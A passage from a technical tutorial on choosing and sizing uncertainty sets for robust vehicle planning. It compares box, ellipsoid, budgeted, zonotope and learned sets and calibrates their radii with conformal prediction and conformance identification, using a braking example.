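| Ellipse | √(1² + 1.5²) | 1.8 m | Gap 0.55 m shorter, speed 0.42 m/s higher |
| Diamond | larger of 1 and 1.5 | 1.5 m | Speed 0.5 m/s higher, gap exact |
| Euclidean ball of radius 1, no scaling | √(1² + 3²) | 3.16 m | Gap 0.32 m shorter, speed 0.95 m/s higher |

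The unscaled ball gives a larger loss than the box because it allows twice the speed error. Its loss also depends on the units. If the software stores speed in km/h, a radius of 1 allows a speed error of only 0.28 m/s, and the loss falls to 1.30 m.

The formula is exact only for a linear margin. Because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, the true loss for the box is 2.52 m, 2 cm more than the estimate.

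Everett and colleagues apply the same formula to a neural network. They replace the network with a linear function that never exceeds it in the set, then subtract the dual norm of that function's scaled gradient. They build the linear function by passing an interval for each input through the layers, which treats the set as a box even if it is an ellipsoid or a diamond. They acknowledge that the result can be overly conservative for those shapes.

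The shape of the set also determines whether the car can brake 0.9 s late, which leaves a margin of only 0.25 m before sensor errors are considered. The gradient of this margin with respect to radar distance and speed is (1, −3.9). With radii of 0.22 m for the distance and 0.03 m/s for the speed, errors in the box can reduce the margin by 0.34 m, which rules out late braking. The largest reduction is 0.22 m for the diamond and 0.249 m for the ellipse, so both allow late braking, though the ellipse does so by less than a millimetre.

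Comparing shapes with equal radii makes the smaller ones look better than they are, because they also cover fewer cases. If the two errors are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in the box, the ellipse covers 79% of cases and the diamond 50%. With six variables, the figures drop to 8% and 0.14%.

Comparing the shapes at equal coverage is fairer. Suppose the errors are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviations of 0.5 m and 0.25 m/s, and the designer scales each shape to cover 95% of cases. The loss for braking immediately is then 2.80 m for the box, 2.37 m for the diamond and 2.21 m for the ellipse, so the diamond no longer has the lowest loss.

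The box is still useful when the designer knows firm limits and accepts no failures. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) notes that a box containing the full range of every variable guarantees that the constraint always holds. It adds that the variables are unlikely to all take their worst values together, which is why researchers developed smaller sets.

### Budgeted sets

Bertsimas and Sim introduced the *budgeted set* in 2004. It keeps the box's limit on each error and adds a limit Γ on their total:

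|*e*ᵢ| ÷ *r*ᵢ ≤ 1 for every *i*, and Σ |*e*ᵢ| ÷ *r*ᵢ ≤ Γ

A budget of 1 gives the diamond, and a budget equal to the number of variables gives the box. For a linear margin and a whole-number budget Γ, the worst loss is the sum of the Γ largest terms |*r*ᵢ*c*ᵢ|.

The difference becomes useful with more than two variables. Suppose the reaction time may also be 0.1 s longer than planned, which requires 1.5 m of extra margin, and the braking 0.4 m/s² weaker, which requires about 1.25 m. With 1 m for the gap and 1.5 m for the speed, the box requires 5.25 m. A budget of 2 requires 3 m because it covers any two of the four errors at full size. The ellipsoid requires 2.66 m.

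*Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) shows that if *n* errors are independent and symmetric around zero, a plan that is safe for the budgeted set fails with probability at most exp(−Γ²/(2*n*)). For four errors and a budget of 2, this bound is 61%, which is too weak to be useful. For 100 errors and a budget of 30, it is 1.1%, and if all 100 errors matter equally, the plan needs only 30% of the margin that the box would require. An ellipsoid three times as large as the one defined above gives the same 1.1% guarantee and, in this case, requires the same margin.

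These guarantees do not hold for errors with a shared cause such as fog. If the designer knows only the averages and covariances of the errors, the survey's bound for an ellipsoid of radius Δ is 1/(1 + Δ²), or 10% at a radius of 3.

In a test on investment portfolios, Bertsimas and colleagues found that the budgeted set usually produced more cautious choices than the ellipsoid. When they randomly altered each past return by up to 2%, the budgeted set's results barely changed, while the ellipsoid's changed substantially. The ellipsoid in that test depended on estimated averages and covariances. A car designer who has to estimate these from few recordings has a similar reason to prefer the budgeted set.

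*When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?* (2026) calls the budgeted set one of the most popular in practice. It also studies a one-sided version with no negative errors, which would suit a set of delays.

Unlike a limit on the number of faulty sensors, a budget requires a radius for every error. If a sensor may report anything, its radius is infinite, so any budget of 1 or more makes the loss infinite when the margin depends directly on that sensor. The designer has to compare the sensors first, as with the three distance readings, and then apply a norm ball or a budget to the remaining error.

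### Errors with a common cause

The sets so far are aligned with the axes, so knowing one error gives no information about the direction of another. Errors with a common cause are often correlated, and an ellipsoid can represent this if the designer tilts it using the covariance of the errors. In the example, if the true gap tends to be shorter when the true speed is higher, with a correlation of 0.8, the margin the ellipse requires rises from 1.80 to 2.38 m. The opposite correlation lowers it to 0.92 m.

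A *zonotope* describes the causes directly. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) defines it by a centre and a list of vectors called generators:

centre + λ₁*g*₁ + … + λₖ*g*ₖ, with every λ between −1 and 1

Each generator of a zonotope can represent one source of error. A box is a zonotope whose generators point along the axes. If the margin is linear in the perturbation, with coefficient vector *c*, its worst loss is the sum of |*c* · *g*ⱼ| over the generators *g*ⱼ.

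Suppose a clock error makes the readings up to 0.05 s older or newer than their time stamps. At 15 m/s, this changes the gap by up to 0.75 m. If the car is also slowing at 2 m/s², it changes the speed by up to 0.1 m/s, and an old reading overstates both quantities. Overstating the gap reduces the margin by 0.75 m, while overstating the speed increases it by 0.3 m. Adding a generator that links these two errors to the original box raises the worst-case loss of margin from 2.5 to 2.95 m. Enlarging the box to cover the two errors independently would raise it to 3.55 m.

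Zonotopes are also convenient for prediction. Over the next 0.1 s the gap shrinks by 0.1 times the speed, so the software multiplies each generator by the same 2×2 matrix, and the speed generator (0, 0.5) becomes (−0.05, 0.5). A new disturbance adds its own generators. The result is still a zonotope, whereas a planner restricted to boxes has to enclose the slanted result in a larger box. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* lists uses of zonotopes in control, state estimation and calculating *reachable sets*, the sets of all states a system can be in at a given time.

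A zonotope is symmetric about its centre. If a delay can only shorten the gap, by 0 to 1.5 m, the zonotope must therefore be centred 0.75 m closer than the reading, with a generator of 0.75 m. *Polytopes*, which are flat-sided convex shapes defined by any list of linear inequalities, need not be symmetric, so they can represent lopsided limits.

When two sensors disagree and leave two separate intervals of possible values, no convex shape can represent them, so the planner has to evaluate each interval in turn.

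### What each shape costs to compute

Computing the dual norm for a single linear margin takes a handful of operations, but a planner that optimises a whole trajectory has to include the worst case in every constraint. Bertsimas and colleagues show that linear constraints combined with a box, diamond, budgeted set or polytope produce a linear program, which software can solve quickly even when it is large. For a budgeted set, the linear program gives the same answer as checking every choice of Γ variables.

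An ellipsoid leads to a second-order cone program, which is harder to solve than the problem for a polytope but still tractable. The ellipsoid can become the easier choice when constraints are quadratic in the uncertain quantities. A single ellipsoid then leads to a semidefinite program, which software can solve efficiently, whereas the problem for general polytopes is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

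The number of corners helps explain this. Stopping distance curves upwards with speed, and such a function reaches its worst case over a polytope at a corner. A box in 20 variables has about a million corners, while a diamond has 40. With two or three uncertain variables, as in the stopping example, checking every corner is easy.

### Limiting how fast an error can change

A perturbation set that bounds the error at each moment separately lets the error jump from one extreme to the other between readings. Suppose the car measures the gap every 0.1 s with an error of up to 1 m, and the planner estimates closing speed from successive readings. Two successive errors can differ by 2 m, so the speed estimate may be wrong by 20 m/s and no plan is safe. If the set also limits the change in error between readings to 5 cm, the speed estimate is wrong by at most 0.5 m/s.

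Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, define such sets with two limits:

‖*p*ₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

Here *p*ₜ is the error at step *t*. They compare this to wind, which rarely blows hard from one direction at one moment and from the opposite direction the next. Once ε̄ reaches 2ε, the limit on change has no effect, because two errors within radius ε can never differ by more than that. In most of their tests, ε̄ was one fifth of ε.

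Limiting how fast errors can change can only shrink the set, so its true worst case can't get worse. But in tests on five simulated legged robots, those using an earlier defence coped reasonably well with errors that could jump and tended to fall over when the errors changed slowly. Loosening the limit made the attacks on this defence weaker. This is probably because steady pushes in one direction do more harm, and an adversary that has to find the worst case through training finds them more easily in the smaller set. Liang and colleagues' own policies, trained against slowly changing errors, scored 45% higher on average than the strongest alternative. A designer who tests a planner only against errors that jump independently may therefore overestimate its safety, even if the set includes the slow ones.

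*Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (2024) considers disturbances to a machine's motion that can be large but change slowly. A controller that ignores the limit on their rate of change is needlessly cautious. The paper's controller estimates the disturbance and cancels it through the control input. A car could handle a road's slope this way, because slope acts on the car much like throttle or brakes. A constant error in the distance reading is harder to remove because the car's own motion doesn't reveal it.

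*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who escalates. The limit on how much the error can change between steps grows at every step by a fraction α of the previous error's size. If the limit starts at 5 cm, α is 0.1 and the error stays near 1 m, the limit passes 2 m after 20 steps. It then has no effect in a set with a radius of 1 m, where two errors can differ by at most 2 m. A growing limit describes a patient attacker better than a drifting sensor, for which a fixed limit is more suitable.

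Limiting how much the error can change between time steps makes the computation larger, because the planner needs a separate error variable for every step. The problem is still a linear program if the margins are linear and the limits use the maximum or sum norm.

### Sets learned from data

Norm balls fit numbers such as gap and speed, but they describe changes to camera images poorly. Fog changes every pixel in a pattern that depends on distance, and a ball large enough to include fog also includes images that no camera would produce.

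Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, illustrate the problem with four changes to a photograph of a rose hip, all the same size in the maximum norm. Noise, blur and altered colour saturation leave the fruit recognisable, but the fourth change turns the picture into one of a different class. They instead propose a polytope for each image, whose flat sides limit movement towards training images of other classes. Their measure gives the harmless changes values of 0.38 to 1.30 and the harmful one 3.16.

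Muthukumar and colleagues study image classification, and only part of their work applies to planning. They exclude changes that turn the pictured object into a different one, because the correct answer then changes too. But when an error makes a pedestrian look like a shadow, the pedestrian is still there, so the planner's set must include such errors.

A *generative model*, a network that produces realistic data, offers another way to describe such errors. Locus Lab, a machine learning research group, explains the method of Wong and Kolter (2020) in a blog post. The model *g* learns from pairs of clean and altered images. It takes a clean image *x* and a short list of numbers *z*, called a latent code, and outputs an altered version of the image. The perturbation set is

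all *g*(*z*, *x*) with ‖*z*‖ ≤ ε

The set of codes is an ordinary norm ball, so existing norm-ball methods can search it even when the set of images has a complicated shape.

Locus Lab writes that readers should be suspicious of a set defined this way, and proposes two tests. The set should contain a close match for every altered image in the data, and the images it generates should on average resemble real ones. The first test detects sets that are too small, and the second detects sets that are too large. The post demonstrates both on one picture of a frog with blur, weather and digital distortions. With a radius of 11, the set reproduced the distorted pictures with a mean squared error below 0.002, and random samples from it had an average error of 0.017. The model had trained on the same pictures, so the demonstration shows how the tests work but gives little evidence about new images.

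The main objection to a learned set is that it inherits the gaps in its training data. If the recordings contain no snow, the model is unlikely to produce it, and a larger radius may add strange images instead of snowy ones.

Supporters may reply that the designer can check the set against data the model has not seen. Locus Lab recommends setting the radius on held-out data, and *A Deep Generative Learning Approach for Two-stage Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2024) reserves part of its data for that purpose. The paper also reports large cost savings over a classical method, even when the generated samples were only moderately realistic.

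A held-out check detects ordinary overfitting but not conditions missing from both parts of the data. If neither part contains snow, the check will pass. A designer who uses a learned set for camera images therefore needs separate recordings of rare conditions, or a hand-written limit such as a maximum time for which every camera may miss an object. Hand-written sets also have gaps, but their limits are easier to inspect.

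### A fixed ball against an ellipsoid that varies with the state

*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) compares two set shapes inside the same model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then replans. The controller relies on a learned model of the vehicle's motion, and the set covers that model's error.

CP-Ball uses a Euclidean ball of the same size everywhere. CP-Ellipsoid uses a second network to predict the size and direction of the error for each state and command. Both set their final scale by applying conformal prediction, a method for setting a radius with a chosen coverage, to recorded errors. The baseline is a standard controller with no safety margin.

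| Simulated test, 10 runs each | Measure | No margin | CP-Ball | CP-Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, familiar states | Failures | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Mean closest distance | 1.152 m | 1.202 m | 1.207 m |
| | Computing time per step | 53.3 ms | 126.6 ms | 126.7 ms |
| Car, unfamiliar region with altered steering and friction | Failures | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| | Mean closest distance | 1.315 m | 1.376 m | 1.464 m |
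| | Computing time per step | 53.7 ms | 131.1 ms | 129.7 ms |
| Quadcopter | Failures | 6 | no result | 2 |
| | Mean closest distance | 0.804 m | no result | 0.809 m |
| | Computing time per step | 63.1 ms | no result | 222 ms |

The distances appear to be measured from the centre of the obstacle, which had a radius of 1 m in the familiar car test and 0.8 m in the quadcopter test. One of the two quadcopter failures with CP-Ellipsoid was a numerical breakdown without a collision.

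In familiar states, the two shapes performed almost identically. In the unfamiliar region, the ellipsoid kept the car 9 cm further from the obstacle on average and took no longer to compute. The failure counts differed by only one run, which could easily be chance. Even zero failures in ten runs is compatible with a true failure rate of about 26%.

The comparison also changes two things at once. CP-Ellipsoid varies with the state and has a different radius in each direction, whereas CP-Ball applies a single radius to position, heading and speed together. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a fixed ellipsoid with a separate radius for each variable, which would have separated the two effects.

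In a further experiment on training gaps, the car started in a region outside the training data, and the model's errors at first fell outside the predicted ellipsoids. They moved back inside as the controller added newly recorded errors to its data, and did so faster when the controller had started with fewer old recordings. Online correction can therefore repair a learned set, but until it does, the car drives with a set that is too small. In the running example, the car reaches the obstacle in 2.7 s if it does not brake, which leaves little time for this correction.

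### Matching faults to shapes

| Fault or error | Suitable shape | Cost to compute | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few errors with firm limits, no failures acceptable | Box | Linear program | Becomes very conservative with many variables |
| Gaussian noise in several variables | Ellipsoid, tilted if the errors are correlated | Second-order cone program | Needs reliable covariances |
| Small faults that occur one at a time | Diamond | Linear program | Allows combinations only at reduced size |
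| Many bounded faults, few of them at once | Budgeted set | Linear program | A common cause can exceed the budget |
| Clock error or another shared cause | Zonotope | Sum over the generators | The list grows with each prediction step |
| Delay and other one-sided errors | Polytope or shifted zonotope | Linear program | A symmetric set around the reading wastes margin |
| One of two sensors wrong, unknown which | Two separate sets | One calculation per set | One action must be safe for both |
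| Drift or slowly changing bias | Box with a limit on change | Linear program with extra variables for each step | A sudden jump breaks the limit |
| Fog, glare or dirt in camera images | Learned set | Search over latent codes | Misses conditions absent from the data |
| Model errors that vary with the state | State-dependent ellipsoid | About 130 ms per step in the simulated car | Can be too small in unfamiliar states |

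## Setting the size from data

After choosing the shape, the designer has to set its radii. In the running example, the planner can brake late only if the distance radius is at most 25 cm. The designer can take a radius from a sensor's datasheet, from recorded errors, or from recordings of how the vehicle moved.

### Multiplying the standard deviation

The quickest method is to set the radius to a multiple of the sensor's standard deviation σ, taken from its datasheet. A Gaussian error with mean zero stays within 1σ in 68% of cases, within 2σ in 95.4% and within 3σ in 99.7%. If a speed sensor has a standard deviation of 3 cm/s, a 2σ radius is 6 cm/s. The designer has to check what the datasheet means by "accuracy", which may be one standard deviation, two, or a maximum error.

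These percentages apply to a single variable. If *n* independent Gaussian errors must all stay within *k* standard deviations, the coverage is

erf(*k* ÷ √2)ⁿ

where erf is the error function, and erf(*k* ÷ √2) is the coverage for one variable. Two standard deviations therefore cover 95.4% of cases for one variable but only 0.954⁶ = 76% for six. Modares, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes*, solve the formula for *k*, so that a designer can start from the coverage. For six variables, 95% coverage takes 2.63σ and 99% takes 3.14σ.

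Many errors have one part with a firm limit and another part that is Gaussian. A *probabilistic zonotope* holds both. It adds random generators to the ordinary ones:

centre + Σ λⱼ*g*ⱼ + Σ νⱼ*h*ⱼ

The λ terms are those of an ordinary zonotope, and each ν is a standard Gaussian variable. Truncating each ν at ±*k* gives an ordinary zonotope that a robust planner can use. Suppose the sensor adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 m to the earlier clock error of up to 0.75 m. Covering one variable with 99% probability requires *k* = 2.58, so the radius is 0.75 + 2.58 × 0.2 = 1.27 m. Modares and colleagues start with a deliberately large set of this kind and use recorded trajectories to shrink it. They demonstrate the method in numerical examples with linear systems.

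The sigma rule needs no recordings, but it depends on assumptions that can't be checked from a datasheet. If the sensor also has a constant bias of 1σ, a 2σ radius covers 84% of cases instead of 95%. If the errors are not Gaussian, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only 75% coverage at 2σ. The standard deviation may also come from conditions unlike those on the road. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) simulated a robot whose Gaussian motion model was tuned for normal ground. The model's 90% region contained the robot's next state in 90% of cases on normal ground but in only 6.4% on slippery ground.

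### Ranking recorded errors

Conformal calibration replaces the Gaussian assumption with *calibration data*, which are recorded cases with known true states, kept aside to set the radius. For the distance to a stopped obstacle, it works as follows:

1. Fix the perception software and choose a score that measures how wrong a reading is. Here the score can be the reported distance minus the true distance, which is positive when the obstacle is closer than reported.
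2. Record *n* approaches that played no part in training the software, and compute one score for each.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one ranked (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted failure rate.
4. Use that score as the radius.

With 99 approaches and a permitted failure rate of 1%, the rank is 100 × 0.99 = 99, so the radius is the largest recorded error. With fewer approaches, the rank is higher than the number of recorded errors, and the method gives no finite radius. Coverage of 99.9% requires at least 999 approaches.

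The proof is a counting argument. The next approach falls outside the radius only if its error is larger than all 99 recorded errors. If nothing distinguishes that approach from the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the probability that it is the largest is 1 in 100.

This argument assumes *exchangeability*. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) defines a sample as exchangeable if reordering it leaves its joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though they are not independent. Errors that grow as a sensor ages are not exchangeable, because their order matters.

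*To Route or to Adapt?* (2026), a study of driving planners in unfamiliar regions, tests this assumption. It pools the planners' errors from the regions they were trained for with those from a new region, shuffles the region labels 10,000 times, and compares the resulting differences in average error with the real one. The errors fail the test, so the radii have no coverage guarantee in the new region. The radii are also very large, at 17, 34 and 68 m. The study calibrated each planner on 12 scenes, and with that few, the rule for 90% coverage sets the radius to the largest of the 12 errors.

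A score can combine the errors in several variables. Dividing each error by its typical size and taking the largest result gives a box, and the coverage applies to all the variables together, whether or not they are independent. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures an error relative to the covariance, gives an ellipsoid. Because the calibration compares each reading with the truth, a set centred on the reading is already the *U*(*ŝ*) that the planner needs.

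Missed objects also need an error score. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) assigns an infinite error to any case in which a required prediction is missing, which is stricter than dropping the case. If perception misses the obstacle in 2% of the recorded approaches, no finite radius reaches 99% coverage, and the designer has to limit the duration of a miss instead.

The guaranteed 99% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets a team might have recorded, so the radius from any one set may cover less than 99% of new cases. With 99 approaches, the chance of this is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. To be 95% confident that the largest recorded error covers 99% of new cases, the team needs 299 approaches.

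*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) finds the same gap on road recordings from nuScenes. Standard calibration met its 90% target on average over 1,000 random splits, but fewer than nine in ten splits reached 90% coverage. Coverage varies less between splits when there is more calibration data. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) repeats a recommendation of about 1,000 calibration cases per object class, which usually keeps coverage between 88% and 92% for a 90% target.

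### Separate radii for separate conditions

A single radius can meet its coverage target on average while failing in every difficult case. If 95% of the calibration approaches were on dry roads, a radius with 95% coverage could in principle fail in every approach on a wet road. *Local calibration* divides the situations into groups and sets a radius for each, so that the coverage holds within every group.

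Marques and Berenson's method, OCULAR, chooses the groups automatically. It takes a camera image in which each pixel has a label, such as "obstacle" or a type of ground, and projects it onto a flat map of the area ahead. A neural network compresses the map into six numbers. A decision tree then uses these numbers, the robot's velocity and its command to group situations with similar errors. Finally, OCULAR ranks the errors within each group, using recordings that were not used to build the groups.

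In the simulation with slippery ground, a single radius calibrated for 90% coverage covered 62% to 72% of cases on that ground, depending on the map. On normal ground it covered every case, but its region had 40 to 53 times the necessary volume. OCULAR covered 91% to 94% of cases on slippery ground and about 91% on normal ground. Its calibration data came entirely from other maps, which had the same two types of ground. A car could use the same approach to apply measurements from one icy road to another, but it would first need data from driving on ice.

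Guaranteeing coverage in each group takes more data. For 99% coverage in each of ten groups, a team needs at least 99 approaches in every group, and data for rare conditions accumulates slowly. The groups also can't be made arbitrarily fine. Marques and Berenson cite a proof that no finite dataset can guarantee coverage for each exact situation unless the perturbation set includes everything.

### Explaining the recorded motion

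The sigma rule and conformal calibration both work on errors that can be measured directly, but disturbances to a vehicle's motion are often hidden. If a car stops 1 m farther along than its model predicts, the cause may be weak brakes, a slope or a wrong position reading. *Conformance identification* therefore looks for the smallest disturbance sets that let the model reproduce every recorded trajectory.

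Suppose that in one braking test, the car measures its position as 0.3 m beyond the prediction after 1 s and 1.0 m short of it after 2 s. The engineer allows for two causes, a constant braking error of up to *r*₁ m/s² and an error of up to *r*₂ m in each position reading. A braking error of *a* shifts the position by 0.5*a* after 1 s and by 2*a* after 2 s. The predicted intervals therefore extend 0.5*r*₁ + *r*₂ and 2*r*₁ + *r*₂ to either side of the prediction, and the engineer minimises the sum of these two distances, 2.5*r*₁ + 2*r*₂.

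*Reachset conformance* requires each measurement to lie in the model's reachable set at that time:

0.5*r*₁ + *r*₂ ≥ 0.3 and 2*r*₁ + *r*₂ ≥ 1.0

The smallest solution is *r*₁ = 0.47 m/s² and *r*₂ = 0.07 m. But it explains the first measurement by weak braking and the second by strong braking, which a constant error cannot do. *Trace conformance* requires one set of disturbances to reproduce the whole sequence of measurements, so a single *a* between −*r*₁ and *r*₁ must satisfy

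|0.3 − 0.5*a*| ≤ *r*₂ and |−1.0 − 2*a*| ≤ *r*₂

The solution is now *r*₁ = 0.28 m/s² and *r*₂ = 0.44 m, with the sum of the intervals 22% larger. Both problems are linear programs, and each further recording adds constraints of the same form.

*Simulation conformance* is stricter still, because the model must also reproduce the vehicle's internal state, such as its speed, from one step to the next. This requires measurements of the full state. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) considers reachset conformance sufficient for avoiding collisions, because the vehicle then cannot reach any output that the model cannot reach. Trace conformance matters for requirements that link different moments, such as slowing down before entering a junction.

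Lützow and Althoff applied an earlier reachset method to EDGAR, a real automated car. They used 84 short recordings to identify measurement errors of up to 2.8 m and 1.8 m in the two position coordinates and 0.79 m/s in speed. Radii of that size are far too large for lane keeping. Lützow and Althoff attribute part of the problem to outliers in the data.

On 304 other recordings, 98.9% of the measurements lay inside the predicted sets. Enlarging the disturbance sets by 20% raised this to 99.2%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. Each recording had ten time steps, so about 33 measurements lay outside before the enlargement, and as many as 11% of the recordings may have had at least one measurement outside. The paper gives no guarantee for unseen data.

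### ConfID and its guarantee

A method from November 2026 supplies that guarantee. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, present ConfID, which handles all three types of conformance with one linear program and changes only the constraints. The engineer provides a model and the directions in which disturbances may act. ConfID then finds *d* scaling factors, one for each direction, which play the part of *r*₁ and *r*₂ in the braking example. If the program used *n* recorded trajectories, the expected coverage of a new one is at least

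1 − *d* ÷ (*n* + 1)

The reasoning resembles the ranking argument. At most *d* recordings determine the solution, and removing any of the others would leave the scaling factors unchanged. A new trajectory falls outside the sets only if it would have helped determine the solution had it been among the recordings, which has probability at most *d*/(*n* + 1). With one scaling factor, the formula gives the same coverage as using the largest recorded error as the radius.

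A second formula covers the risk of an unlucky set of recordings. The coverage is at least 1 − ε with a confidence of at least

1 − Σ (from *i* = 0 to *d* − 1) C(*n*, *i*) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. Lützow and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated pendulum that has five scaling factors. With 500 traces, the coverage is at least 95% with a confidence above 99.9999%. Raising the coverage to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 traces.

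The two formulas give the following minimum numbers of recordings.

| Method and guarantee | 95% coverage | 99% coverage | 99.9% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radius, on average | 19 | 99 | 999 |
| One radius, with 95% confidence | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| Five scaling factors, on average | 99 | 499 | 4,999 |
| Five scaling factors, with 95% confidence | 181 | 913 | about 9,150 |

Each extra direction of disturbance therefore requires more recordings. The formulas also assume that the trajectories are independent and come from the same distribution as those the vehicle will later rely on.

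Lützow and colleagues compared ConfID with two alternatives, using 200 recordings and repeating each test 50 times. Split calibration runs the linear program on most of the recordings, then rescales the result using conformal calibration on the rest. The residual box method encloses the model's prediction errors in a box and rescales it the same way.

All three came within about one percentage point of the expected coverage, but ConfID was more consistent. On a simulated quadrotor with 16 scaling factors, it covered at least 90% of new cases in every repetition. Split calibration fell below 90% in up to 12 of the 50 repetitions and the residual box in up to 16, probably because their final scaling used only 12 recordings, while ConfID used all 200. Split calibration's sets were about the same size as ConfID's. For trace conformance, the residual boxes were 30% wider on the quadrotor and 10%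 wider on the robot.

The stricter trace conformance barely enlarged the sets in these tests. On the quadrotor, the trace-conformant sets were 1% larger than the reachset-conformant ones, which reproduced none of the unseen traces. Simulation conformance made the sets 67% larger.

ConfID's data came from a simulated pendulum, a simulated quadrotor and a real industrial robot arm, so the comparison doesn't show how it would perform on a car. For nonlinear models, ConfID uses a linear approximation and enlarges the sets to cover the approximation error, which made them 7% to 30% larger on the quadrotor. For some of the robot models, the bound on this error grew without limit over several steps because friction changes abruptly near zero speed.

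### Counting frames as cases

A camera that takes ten frames per second produces 1,000 frames in 100 s. These frames all share one road, one light level and one sensor calibration, so their number alone does not justify claiming 99.9% coverage. If the lidar is misaligned by 20 cm that day, the error appears in every frame, and the 1,000 frames give no more information about the misalignment on other days than a single frame does.

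A team makes the same mistake if it assigns frames to training and calibration at random, because nearly identical neighbours end up in both sets and the calibration errors come out too small. *Predictive Semantic Safety* avoids this by splitting the data by complete trajectories and counting each trajectory as one example. When the data form one long series, it helps to leave a gap between the periods used for different purposes. *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns traffic management rather than vehicles, leaves six hours between the calibration and test periods.

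Counting this way makes datasets much smaller. The nuScenes dataset contains hundreds of thousands of sensor readings but at most 1,000 cases, which is just enough for one 99.9% radius. Scenes used to train the perception software don't count, and neither do scenes without the relevant kind of object. The robot tests of ConfID have a similar problem, because Lützow and colleagues cut their cases at random from recordings of 34 movements, so a test case may come from the same recording as one used for fitting.

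### Coverage at each step and over a whole drive

A 5 s plan with a step every 0.1 s has 50 steps. If the set covers the error with 99% probability at each step, the probability that it covers the error at every step can be much lower. The *union bound* adds the failure probabilities, 50 × 1% = 50%, so it guarantees only 50% coverage over the whole plan. If the errors at different steps were independent, coverage would be 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%. If the failures always occurred together, it would be 99%. The per-step coverage alone doesn't determine where the true figure lies between 50% and 99%.

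One way to cover the whole plan is to divide the permitted failures among its steps. For 99% coverage of a 50-step plan, each step may fail in 0.02% of cases, but conformal calibration then needs at least 4,999 recorded trajectories to give a finite radius.

It is usually better to score each trajectory by its largest error at any step. Ranking these scores gives a radius that covers whole trajectories, and 99 scores are enough for 99% coverage. Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto (2025) do this for simulated systems in *Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. With a plain maximum, though, large errors late in the plan also enlarge the set at the beginning.

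Vogel, Carron and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems*, therefore divide the error at each step by its typical size at that step before taking the maximum. They estimated these typical sizes from 250 simulated trajectories of an inverted pendulum and calibrated the radius on another 500. The target was for 90% of error trajectories to stay inside the set at every step, and in a test with noisy measurements, 92.3% of new ones did. For comparison, they calculated a radius from Chebyshev's inequality and the union bound, which comes to 49 standard deviations over 120 steps.

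Coverage measured over whole trajectories still applies only to trajectories as long as the recorded ones. If a radius has 99% coverage for one approach to an obstacle, the perturbation can still exceed it in one approach out of 100, and a car may make dozens of approaches in a day. The coverage target should therefore be set for the unit of driving that matters for safety, and choosing how high to set it involves trading safety against performance.

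### Calibrating in good weather and driving in bad

Exchangeability fails if the calibration data come from clear days and the car then drives at night or in fog. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured the effect on road images. They calibrated the confidence threshold above which a camera-based detector reports an object, aiming to miss at most 20% of objects on average. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. In another set of images, one threshold for all weather missed 25% in fog and exceeded the 20% limit in 98% of random splits of the data.

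Taylor and colleagues then calibrated a separate threshold for each condition. This brought the misses back to the limit, but at night it produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, so many that a planner guarding against all of them could hardly drive. The method also requires identifying the current condition, and the team could not reliably recognise fog from the camera alone.

Not every change in conditions changes the radius needed. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses nuScenes to measure the errors of predictions that assume other road users keep a constant velocity. The 90th-percentile error was 23.9 m in Boston and 23.7 m in Singapore, so a radius from one city works in the other. But it was 20.2 m for vehicles going straight and 29.7 m for vehicles that were turning. A radius calibrated on straight driving covered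 only 67% of turns, against a target of 90%. A method that corrected for the change restored coverage to 90.5%. A team should therefore compare error distributions across conditions, then group its data by the conditions that change them.

If the car cannot tell which condition applies, it can use the largest radius of any group. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this on varying mixtures of 26 kinds of data. Unlike standard calibration, the largest radius kept the target coverage in every mixture. But it covered far more than necessary, so a car using it would drive as cautiously on a dry day as in fog.

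A planner can also adjust the radius during operation. The method in the traffic-management study lowers the permitted failure rate after each error that falls outside the set, which enlarges the set. It raises the rate slightly after each error inside. A car could do the same for distances, because it measures an obstacle more accurately as it gets closer. But such rules control the failure rate only over the long run.

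Changing the threshold cannot prevent every failure. In the images that Taylor and colleagues used, the detector missed 11% to 18% of the objects even at its lowest confidence setting. A team that requires a lower miss rate needs a better detector or another sensor.

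## Extending the set over time to cover other road users

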